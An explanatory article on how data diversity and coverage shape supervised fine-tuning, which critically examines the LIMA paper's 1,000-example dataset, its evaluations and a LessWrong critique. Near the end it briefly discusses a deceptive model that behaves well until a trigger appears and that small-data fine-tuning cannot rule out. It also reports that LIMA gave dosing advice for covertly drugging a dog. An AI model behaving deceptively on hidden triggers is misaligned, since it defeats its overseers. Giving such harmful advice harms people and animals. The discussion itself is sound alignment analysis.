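# Data diversity and coverage in supervised fine-tuning for instruction following, and what LIMA and other small curated datasets showed

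## What supervised fine-tuning does, and what diversity and coverage mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a large language model on example prompts and responses, raising the probability that the model gives each response to its prompt. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which has learned a lot but continues text instead of answering requests. Given the question "How do I poach an egg?", it may well produce more questions about eggs. SFT turns the base model into an assistant. Researchers have argued about how many examples this takes, and how varied they must be, since *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) showed that 1,000 curated examples could produce a competitive assistant.

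SFT is seldom the last stage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they built OpenAI's InstructGPT models, using a sequence of stages that became common. They first fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers at a time, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the SFT model so that its answers earned a higher predicted reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Both count here as *preference training*. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers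 also run reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward.

All of these methods start from an existing model, usually the SFT model. A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the *initial policy* is the one that preference training or reinforcement learning starts from.

### What the loss fits

For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the response:

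$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here D is the dataset, π is the policy and θ stands for the model's parameters. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the response tokens before it. The prompt tokens usually add nothing to the loss. For example, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave them a weight of zero in *Self-Instruct*.

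Suppose the dataset holds four demonstrations for the egg question, three of them numbered lists and one a paragraph of prose. Write p̂(y) for the frequency of each response among the four. The average loss on this prompt is then

$$-\sum_y \hat p(y)\log \pi(y) = H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, is fixed. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between data and policy and reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two match. The best-fitting policy therefore gives lists a probability of 0.75 and prose 0.25, as in the data. (If the three lists differ in wording, each of the four texts gets 0.25, and the lists still add up to 0.75.) With natural logarithms, and counting only the choice of format, the loss is 0.56 for that policy, 0.69 for an even split and 1.16 for a policy that writes lists 99% of the time. The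 last loss is the highest because that policy gives the format of the single prose demonstration a probability of only 0.01.

This calculation doesn't measure which format is better. It also causes a problem for rare responses, which *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a model of only two outcomes. The fitted probability is the observed frequency, so an outcome that never appears in the data gets probability zero. If one cook in 200 would recommend the microwave, a sample of 100 cooks contains no microwave answer about 61% of the time.

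Real datasets, though, mostly have one demonstration per prompt rather than four, sometimes by design. Wang and colleagues, for example, filtered out cases with the same input and different outputs. For each prompt with one demonstration, the best-fitting policy therefore puts all its probability on that text. The loss constrains the policy only on prompts in the data, so its behaviour on a new prompt depends on how it generalises. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cookery questions with one answer each, and 750 of the answers are lists. If nothing in the questions predicts the format, the best guess for a new cookery question is a list with probability 0.75. If "how" questions have lists and "why" questions have prose, the model can learn that rule instead, and it will then answer any single question in much the same format every time.

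*Distributional Generalization* (2020), a study of classifiers, gives evidence that frequencies do carry over in this way. In its opening experiment, each training image was labeled either object or animal, and some of the cats were mislabeled as objects. A network that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then labeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, about the same share as in the training data. It labeled most other animals correctly. A classifier with the best possible accuracy would have labeled all the cats as animals.

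There is also related evidence from language models, which is closer to instruction following than the evidence from images. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), a model fine-tuned on tasks with many valid outputs, each with a target probability, also spread its answers on tasks absent from training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) measured a similar transfer. Its prompts gave a distribution over at most six options, such as the colours of balls in an urn or a country's answers to a survey question, and asked for one draw. Before training, the error against the stated distribution was 0.25 on both tasks, even at the best setting of sampling randomness. After training, it was 0.04 and 0.03 on new prompts. The error also fell on a task about book preferences that was left out of training. These results make it plausible that a mixture transfers between prompts. But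 both projects deliberately trained for spread, so it remains unclear how faithfully a model learns the mixture in ordinary data with one response per prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning also pushes probability away from valid alternatives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work through a single training step on four candidate tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the one in the data. The step changes the tokens' scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Each alternative's score falls in proportion to its current probability, whether the token was wrong or just not the one in the data. Training on "I like coffee", for example, lowers the score of "tea". Nothing in the process stops it before the observed token has all the probability, which *SED-SFT* (2026) describes as rapid convergence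 along a single correct path. When a prompt has several demonstrations, their effects balance once the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, but when it has one, the only resistance comes from what the model has learned elsewhere.

An actual SFT model therefore falls somewhere between copying the mixture faithfully and being overconfident in one kind of answer, depending partly on how long it is trained. Developers do not always want the model with the lowest loss on unseen examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the data because human ratings kept improving, even though loss on unseen examples got worse after the first pass.

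Habits learned in SFT carry over into later training. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers compared came from SFT models, and the reinforcement learning stage penalised moving away from the SFT model. If an SFT model answers the egg question with a list 99% of the time, nine samples from it will all be lists 91% of the time, and labellers then cannot show a preference for prose.

### Five meanings of two words

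Papers on supervised fine-tuning use "diversity" and "coverage" each in several senses. A dataset of prompts and responses for training a cooking assistant can illustrate them.

- *Prompt diversity* is how many different kinds of request the SFT data contains. Ten thousand requests for cake recipes have little of it. A few hundred requests for recipes, substitutions, shopping lists and explanations of why a sauce split have more.
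- *Response diversity* is how varied the responses in the data are in content, wording and approach. The dataset might answer every question with a numbered list, or it might mix lists, prose and questions back to the user, and poach some eggs in a pan and others in a microwave.
- *Output diversity* belongs to the trained model. Ask it twenty times what to cook with leeks and eggs, and count the different dishes.
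- *Data coverage* is how well a dataset represents all regions of the prompts or tasks it stands for. If one user in ten asks about allergies and the dataset has no such question, coverage is poor however many cuisines it includes.
- *Policy coverage* is whether the model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Suppose a user wants a recipe for six rescaled to feed ten and the model gets the quantities right once in a hundred tries. The right answer is within reach, but only just.

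A dataset can have some of these properties without the others, in almost any combination. LIMA's training data was designed to combine varied prompts with a uniform response style. A dataset can have very diverse prompts and still omit the allergy questions. Twenty different leek dishes don't help if they are all inedible, because output diversity is high but policy coverage is poor.

Authors seldom say which kind of diversity or coverage they mean. When Li and colleagues write about preserving diversity, they mean the diversity of a model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues judge two earlier training collections insufficiently diverse, referring mainly to the tasks and inputs in the data. "Broad-coverage" in *Self-Instruct* describes a set of instructions, while coverage in *The Coverage Principle* is a property of a model's probabilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*,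 do distinguish a dataset's instructions from its responses, and point out that most earlier work varied only the instructions, although training conventionally supervises only the responses. They also list six numerical measures of dataset diversity in use. One is average text length, by which a dataset with longer texts counts as more diverse.

### Three ways to score the result

*Win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or model, prefers one model's response to another's. It depends on the models compared, the judge and the prompts. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt in 71%. Disagreement between judges makes small differences between models hard to measure, and the labellers who had produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

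Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Some evaluations score multiple-choice questions without using generated text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the T0 model, takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model can therefore score well even if its written replies ramble, and improving its writing may not raise its score.

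The third measure is *pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses is correct. If each independent sample succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With a success chance of 1% per sample, pass@16 is about 15%; with 5% it is about 56%. Inserting an observed success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The usual remedy is to draw n samples, with n at least K, count the c correct ones and compute

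$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

Results are averaged over many prompts, so two policies with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@K at higher K. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at K = 16 the first policy is close to 100% and the second is still at 50%. This makes pass@K a natural test of policy coverage on tasks with checkable answers, and a better one than output diversity alone. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding a reward for randomness during SFT made token choices more varied without improving pass@32.

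### Instruction data before LIMA

The first large instruction collections reused existing datasets from natural language processing. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) turned the guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers into Natural Instructions, a collection with 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Its models did better on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew, but only if the instructions were part of the input. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks.

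Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They grouped 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and tested the model on whole clusters held out of fine-tuning. Average performance rose as they added training clusters and showed no sign of levelling off at seven, although the sentiment analysis cluster added little. The same training worsened performance on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. T0 came from a parallel effort in which 36 contributors wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets in deliberately varied styles. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on held-out tasks and made scores less sensitive to prompt wording.

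These collections had many tasks, but the mix differed from what people ask an assistant to do. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples each from FLAN and T0 and compared the results with their own SFT model. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model about 30% of the time and the T0 version about 27%. Classification and question answering, which are common in the academic datasets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The SFT model had an advantage because its training prompts came largely from the same source as the test prompts. That advantage is a difference in data coverage, and the far larger number of examples from FLAN and T0 did not make up for it.

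Human demonstrations are expensive, so researchers next had a model write demonstrations. Wang and colleagues started Self-Instruct with 175 hand-written tasks and prompted GPT-3 for more, keeping a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from those already in the pool, until they had 52,445 instructions. One of the team checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the whole set brought its performance close to that of an early InstructGPT model on a benchmark of unseen tasks.

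Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure in *Alpaca* and used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is a rough tie. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to text-davinci-003's shorter outputs in the training data.

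## LIMA: 1,000 curated examples and the tests behind its claim

After Taori and colleagues made instruction data cheap by having a model write it, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried using much less data. In 2023 they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no preference training afterwards, and called the result LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment".

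LIMA introduced the *superficial alignment hypothesis* and set out to test it. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including both SFT and RLHF. A base model might continue "How do I poach an egg?" with more questions, forum banter, a cookbook entry or clear instructions. According to the hypothesis, fine-tuning makes the clear instructions much more likely but adds almost nothing to what the model knows about eggs.

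Zhou and colleagues reasoned that, if that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model sufficiently. They did not define "sufficiently" or put a number on "almost entirely", although later researchers have proposed formal versions. The experiment tests the hypothesis only indirectly, through this prediction, and other accounts also predict that a small dataset could do well. Fine-tuning might teach a real skill that needs few examples, or judges might notice little besides format. A good result for LIMA is therefore modest support for the hypothesis, unless the test can separate what a model knows from how it writes.

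### Where the examples came from

Three quarters of the examples came from community websites. The researchers wrote or edited the rest.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
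| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

Stack Exchange is a family of 179 question-and-answer sites. The team dropped five niche sites, split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, and drew 200 examples from each group. They sampled with a temperature of 3 so that the biggest sites wouldn't dominate. This usually means picking each site with a probability proportional to the cube root of its size, so a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is picked only ten times as often. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, along with the top answer if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person and answers that mentioned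 other answers. It also stripped links and images but kept lists and code.

The LIMA team chose each wikiHow example by picking one of 19 categories at random and then an article within it, using the title as the prompt and the article as the response. The site has more than 240,000 how-to articles. The team selected Reddit examples more carefully because the most popular answers there are often jokes. They chose 150 pieces by hand from WritingPrompts, a forum where users write fiction to a given premise. They also took one example from each of 50 text-generation tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, such as summarising and paraphrasing, and lightly edited some of the examples for style.

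The researchers then wrote and answered 200 prompts based on their own interests and those of their friends. Thirteen of these prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers refused them in whole or in part and explained why.

LIMA's training examples pair varied prompts with responses in a similar style, that of a helpful assistant. In the answers they wrote themselves, the researchers usually acknowledged the question before answering it. They report, without giving figures, that this consistent format helped in early experiments, and they guess that it works a little like telling a model to think step by step.

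It's unclear how uniform the responses are, since a wikiHow article has little in common with a love poem and the average length varies twentyfold between sources. More importantly, the team never trained a comparison model on responses in deliberately mixed styles. LIMA therefore shows that varied prompts with roughly uniform responses can work, but not that uniform responses work better than varied ones.

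The researchers wrote only a fifth of LIMA's responses themselves, and these hold about a tenth of the response tokens. The 200 wikiHow articles hold more than half. Because the SFT loss is summed over response tokens, these articles contribute more to it than all the other examples combined, or nearly as much once the team had trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens.

GAIR's public release, *Dataset for LIMA*, has 1,030 training examples because it includes 30 dialogues the team added later. Other developers have reused the data widely, and GAIR lists 154 models trained on it.

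### Training, and a checkpoint chosen by hand

Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 passes over the data in batches of 32, or fewer than 500 parameter updates. They marked the end of each turn with a new token because the base model might already have learned another meaning for its usual end-of-text token.

The LIMA team chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, rather than keeping the final one, using 50 held-out development prompts. The guide would normally have been perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, which is ordinarily a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of its answers rose too. The team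 saw similar trends at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern with InstructGPT.

The loss suggests an explanation, though Zhou and colleagues did not test it. A model that grows more confident in one way of answering gives less probability to the answers other people wrote, so its held-out perplexity rises. A reader who sees a single response notices only whether it is good. If this explanation is right, LIMA improved partly by producing less diverse output, though the team did not measure diversity.

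### The human study

The main test used 300 prompts, 230 from a second group of the researchers and 70 from AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open questions. LIMA and five other models each gave one response per prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's, in random order and without model names, and marked one or neither as significantly better.

The team compared LIMA with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (DaVinci003 below) and a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which the team made by fine-tuning LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The team collected the responses in April 2023. All the commercial models are long out of date, so the figures show only how far 1,000 examples could take a model at that time.

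| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or better | Equal or better, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 34% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 53% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 77% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 83% |

Zhou and colleagues reported the "equal or better" figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 in their abstract. More than half of the 43% against GPT-4 consists of ties, and crowd workers preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as they preferred LIMA. With ties left out, LIMA won 24% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 31% with Claude, 44% with Bard, 56% with DaVinci003 and 67% with Alpaca.

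Counting ties as successes also means that two equally good models would each score above 50%. If a model were compared with an exact copy of itself and a quarter of the comparisons were ties, it would win 37.5%, lose 37.5%, and be "equal or better" in 62.5%. LIMA's 58% against Bard is therefore slightly below the score expected of equal models.

LIMA's results against DaVinci003 and Bard are also uncertain. Human judges preferred LIMA to DaVinci003 on about 132 prompts and DaVinci003 on about 105. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in twelve, and the gap with Bard is no clearer. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the human judges, favoured LIMA over DaVinci003 by a wider margin, 54% to 23%. In the human evaluation, LIMA was clearly ahead of Alpaca, clearly behind Claude and GPT-4, and close to DaVinci003 and Bard.

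To check the judging, Zhou and colleagues had several annotators label the same 50 comparisons. A pair of annotators scored one point for agreeing and half a point if only one of them marked a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with each other and 78% with GPT-4. The half points make agreement look stronger than it is because they raise the score expected by chance. Two annotators who each picked at random, with a 40% chance of choosing either model and a 20% chance of marking a tie, would score 52%.

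### What the comparisons isolate

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the results "strongly" support their hypothesis and show the importance of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They found the win over DaVinci003 striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different base models, and their developers used different data and methods. LIMA may have won because of a better base model, better demonstrations or a poor fit between DaVinci003 and these prompts. Measuring the effect of RLHF would require applying it to LLaMA 65B and comparing the result with LIMA. In a July 2023 talk, Zhou listed a comparison between SFT and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, as an open question.

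The study also didn't compare LIMA with the base LLaMA 65B model, so it can't show how much the 1,000 examples added. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* later took LIMA's suggestion further and reported strong results from examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

Alpaca 65B is the best-controlled comparison because it shares LIMA's base model. LIMA beat it, which is good evidence that 1,000 examples can be better than 52,000, but the two datasets differ in more than size. DaVinci003 wrote Alpaca's responses, and human judges put LIMA slightly ahead of DaVinci003 itself. A model that imitates DaVinci003 would probably do no better than the original, whether it learned from 1,000 of its answers or 52,000. Alpaca also learned from short answers, whereas LIMA's training responses average almost 700 tokens.

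For *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard instruction datasets. Models trained on these examples consistently beat models trained on LIMA's curated data, as judged by GPT-4 and PaLM-2. The judges may favor longer answers, so the finding doesn't prove that the longer training data made a more useful assistant. But it supports LIMA's claim about quantity and weakens the case for careful curation, since sorting by length requires no judgement.

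The choice of prompts could have helped LIMA. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, one to write training prompts and the other to write test prompts, but they admit that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that the data shows some shared assumptions. Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example with a related format. This resembles the advantage that InstructGPT's SFT model had over FLAN and T0 on prompts from OpenAI's own customers. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues point out that the commercial models may have trained on millions of real user prompts.

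### Grades and refusals

Because the commercial models were such a demanding comparison, the team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other models' answers. They rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. The claim that LIMA meets the requirements of 88% of prompts comes from these grades. They then collected 20 prompts with no related training example, seven from the original 50 and 13 new ones, and rated nine answers excellent, seven acceptable and four failures. The failure rate was higher, 20% against 12%, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

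One of the unfamiliar prompts asked LIMA to order a large pizza. It replied "Sure", gave a placeholder where a link should be, explained how to fill a shopping cart, and then said that it could not place the order. LIMA responded in the style of an assistant to a request well outside its training data, but it also agreed to a task it couldn't do.

The people who built the model assigned these grades themselves, and they did not grade any other model's answers on the same scale. A fluent answer containing a false claim could also pass. Zhou acknowledged in her talk that the truthfulness of answers to specialised questions is hard to assess without experts. This matters because half of the hypothesis concerns knowledge.

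The 300 test prompts included 30 sensitive ones. LIMA responded safely to 24 of them (80%), including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked for something to slip into its food that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidance.

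Thirteen refusals in the training data were evidently not enough to make LIMA reliably safe. How much they helped is unknown, because the team did not train a version of LIMA without them or grade the other models' answers to the same 30 prompts for safety.

### Varying diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets to find out why so little data was enough. Each dataset had at least 2,000 examples, because that made training more stable for models of this size. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

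| Training set (2,000 examples) | Prompts | Responses | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | Selected for score, length and style | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | Edited articles | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Unselected | 3.33 |

The LIMA team measured the effect of prompt diversity by comparing a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data with one trained on wikiHow, and the Stack Exchange model scored 0.34 points higher. They acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways, and they do. In LIMA's training set, the average wikiHow response is about three and a half times as long as the average Stack Exchange response. wikiHow responses are also articles in numbered parts, a format that doesn't suit many requests. A model trained only on these articles might do badly because its prompts were too similar or because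 its responses were too similar.

wikiHow's formatting, though, should have helped it, because its articles are full of headings and numbered steps. The grading instructions reserve a 6 for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make the text easier to read, and they describe a 5 as poorly organised, so an excellent answer in plain prose has no obvious place on the scale. The model trained on wikiHow still got the lower grade, so the rubric can't explain Stack Exchange's advantage. A cleaner test of prompt diversity would stay within one source and compare, say, 2,000 examples from three Stack Exchange sites with 2,000 from all of them.

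To test quality, the team compared filtered and unfiltered data from the same source, Stack Exchange. The half-point difference is larger than the one for diversity. But the filter required a well-rated answer, a minimum length of 1,200 characters and an impersonal style with no references to other posts. The length rule alone could produce part of the gain, because the rubric gives a 3 to a clear and complete answer that lacks detail and at least a 4 to a detailed one. "Quality" in this experiment includes length and uniformity of style, so the result doesn't show whether better content or more consistent form made the difference.

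The third experiment increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000, but grades stayed flat. Zhou and colleagues inferred that more data alone does not improve alignment, which depends on the diversity of prompts as long as the responses stay good. Zhou explained in her talk that additional Stack Exchange examples add no new kinds of task.

This is plausible, but the experiment tested only the part about quantity. All the additional data came from one source, so the experiment doesn't show what 30,000 examples of new kinds would have done. GPT-3.5's scores might also not have reflected an improvement in accuracy, because the rubric covered clarity, completeness and detail but not truth directly. The choice of 1,000 examples was also untested, because LIMA has no 65-billion-parameter counterpart trained on 100 or 10,000 examples of the same kind.

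Adding 30,000 examples neither raised nor lowered the 7-billion-parameter models' grades. This result does not support the claim in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) that LIMA's approach improves generalisation by focusing on a smaller set of examples.

### Thirty dialogues and six formatting examples

Each of the 1,000 examples consists of one prompt and one response, but Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA in ten live conversations. It could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. It failed in 15 of the 42 turns.

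The team then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned LLaMA again from the start on all 1,030 examples and held ten conversations that began with the same prompts as before. This time the model failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%.

In the conversation printed in the paper, the user asks where the model would go first in a time machine. The original LIMA answers with the Moon landing and, when asked to turn that answer into a fictional essay, mostly repeats it. The version trained with dialogues answers with ancient Egypt, then writes a story that includes a meal with the pharaoh's adviser.

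Turns in the same conversation are not independent, so counting 42 and 46 turns overstates the amount of evidence. Comparing the ten whole conversations is safer. The new version was significantly better in seven and tied in three. If neither version had an advantage, the same one would win all seven untied conversations only about 1.6% of the time. The improvement is probably real, even though the researchers did the grading and a live conversation can develop differently each time.

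Zhou and colleagues took this as further evidence that pretraining supplies the ability and a little fine-tuning brings it out. Of their experiments, this one supports the hypothesis best. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to keep track of a conversation from scratch, and LLaMA had presumably been trained on many forum threads. But ordinary web text contains a lot of conversation, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to abilities that pretraining covers thinly. Zhou said in her talk that LIMA was weak at code and mathematics, both because the base model had been trained on too little of either and because LIMA's own data lacked well-suited examples.

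Adding formatting examples had a similar effect, though there is less evidence for it. In early experiments, LIMA often failed on prompts that specified the structure of the answer. The team added six examples with such constraints, including a product page with three prescribed headings and a set of questions and answers about an article. The final 1,000 examples include these six, so the comparison is between 994 examples and 1,000. One test prompt asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named elements. The earlier version wrote a plan with its own headings, beginning with an executive summary. The final version used the five elements in order, although its training data contains no marketing plans.

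Zhou and colleagues say that responses to such prompts greatly improved, but they tried only a few questions, printed two and gave no count. Still, both additions suggest that the composition of a small dataset matters a great deal, even when every example is good. The team noticed weaknesses on their development prompts and fixed at least one before settling on the final set. That testing and fixing was part of the work of building the dataset, and they name the mental effort of making such examples, and the difficulty of scaling it up, as the method's main limitation.

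### The LessWrong critique, and what remains

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI risk among other subjects, criticized the paper soon afterwards. Its author had hoped the hypothesis was true, because it would suggest a simple way to build a safe system, by pretraining on the internet and then fine-tuning on a small set of safe and competent responses. The author calls the paper misleading and makes seven objections, several of them about measurement.

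One objection concerns ties. The post estimates what would happen if judges always had to choose. It assumes that the strength of a judge's preference follows a normal distribution and that judges declare a tie when it falls within a band around zero. The observed wins, ties and losses then determine the distribution's centre, and the share on LIMA's side of zero is its estimated win rate. This gives LIMA 29% against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. Splitting the ties evenly gives almost the same figures, so the estimates depend little on the assumed distribution. The objection is sound as a criticism of how the results were presented, but Zhou and colleagues did report wins, ties and losses separately and said that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

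The post mainly criticizes the lack of benchmark tests. It argues that users care whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write working code, which a preference between two responses doesn't show, and that using several different measurements is safer than relying on one. One commenter disagreed, replying that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, measure capabilities that alignment training is very unlikely to improve. Another thought human evaluation was generally better than benchmarks, whose questions can end up in training data and are sometimes badly designed.

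The reply about capabilities is fair for ranking assistants, but not for testing the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that fine-tuning adds almost no knowledge or capability. Flat MMLU scores after much more SFT would have supported the hypothesis, and rising scores would have counted against it. Benchmarks could have separated knowledge from format, which preferences could not. Later researchers ran such tests. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), for example, found that 1,000 task-specific examples did far better than LIMA's data on mathematics and multi-step questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) interprets the work that followed LIMA as showing that much of what alignment changes is stylistic, but suggests that reasoning may be an exception.

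The post's author objects that the researchers chose most of the safety test prompts themselves, and cites Schneier's law, a saying from cryptography that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. LIMA's 80% would mean more if the researchers had tested other models on the same 30 prompts, which the post's author estimated in the comments would have taken two to five hours of work. Zhou and colleagues have no good answer to this in their paper, but they acknowledge that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a poor response, and that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product.

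The post also argues that preference tests are the wrong way to evaluate RLHF, because it sees RLHF's purpose as safety and consistency. It claims that a chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses the user 10% of the time would still win. Whether it would win depends on how much better its other answers are. If it loses every comparison in which it is abusive, it has to win about 56% of the others to come out ahead. If it is abusive only 1% of the time, it needs about 51%, so the argument works best for rare failures. The post's view of RLHF's purpose is also one-sided, since Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on labellers' rankings of answers, which is very close to what LIMA's judges were asked for.

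The last objection is theoretical, and the author presents it as a personal opinion. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including harmful and deceptive ones. A deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger appears would respond exactly as an honest one would to every example in a small dataset. Fine-tuning on those examples therefore can't rule out the deceptive writer, but RLHF might, because it no longer trains the model simply to predict text.

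The first half of this follows from the SFT loss, which constrains the model only on the prompts in the data. RLHF has an advantage over SFT on fixed demonstrations because it can penalise bad responses that the model produces during training. But if the trigger never comes up in training, RLHF doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently either. A larger or more varied dataset may contain more of the triggers, which is an argument about coverage more than about the choice between SFT and RLHF.

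A commenter objected that the superficial alignment hypothesis never promised to *ensure* good behaviour. The author replied that the criticism was aimed at the corollary that a small set of examples is sufficient, and conceded that Zhou and colleagues might have a low standard in mind, such as safe responses 80% of the time. Much of the disagreement is over what "sufficient" means, which was left undefined. If it means enough to produce an assistant whose answers people often like, 1,000 examples were sufficient in 2023, and it was surprising then that so few could train a model to compete with DaVinci003 at all. Another commenter wanted confidence that a system is safe on any input, however adversarial. LIMA did not meet that standard, since it gave unsafe answers to four of the ten malicious prompts its own makers chose.

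## Later tests of LIMA with benchmarks and other training settings

Zhou and colleagues evaluated LIMA almost entirely by whether judges preferred its answers, so their study couldn't show how often they were correct. Other researchers have since taken models trained on LIMA's data and other instruction datasets and tested them on questions with known answers. Some also changed the base model, the training settings or the judge, and the datasets' rankings often changed too.

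### Style without accuracy

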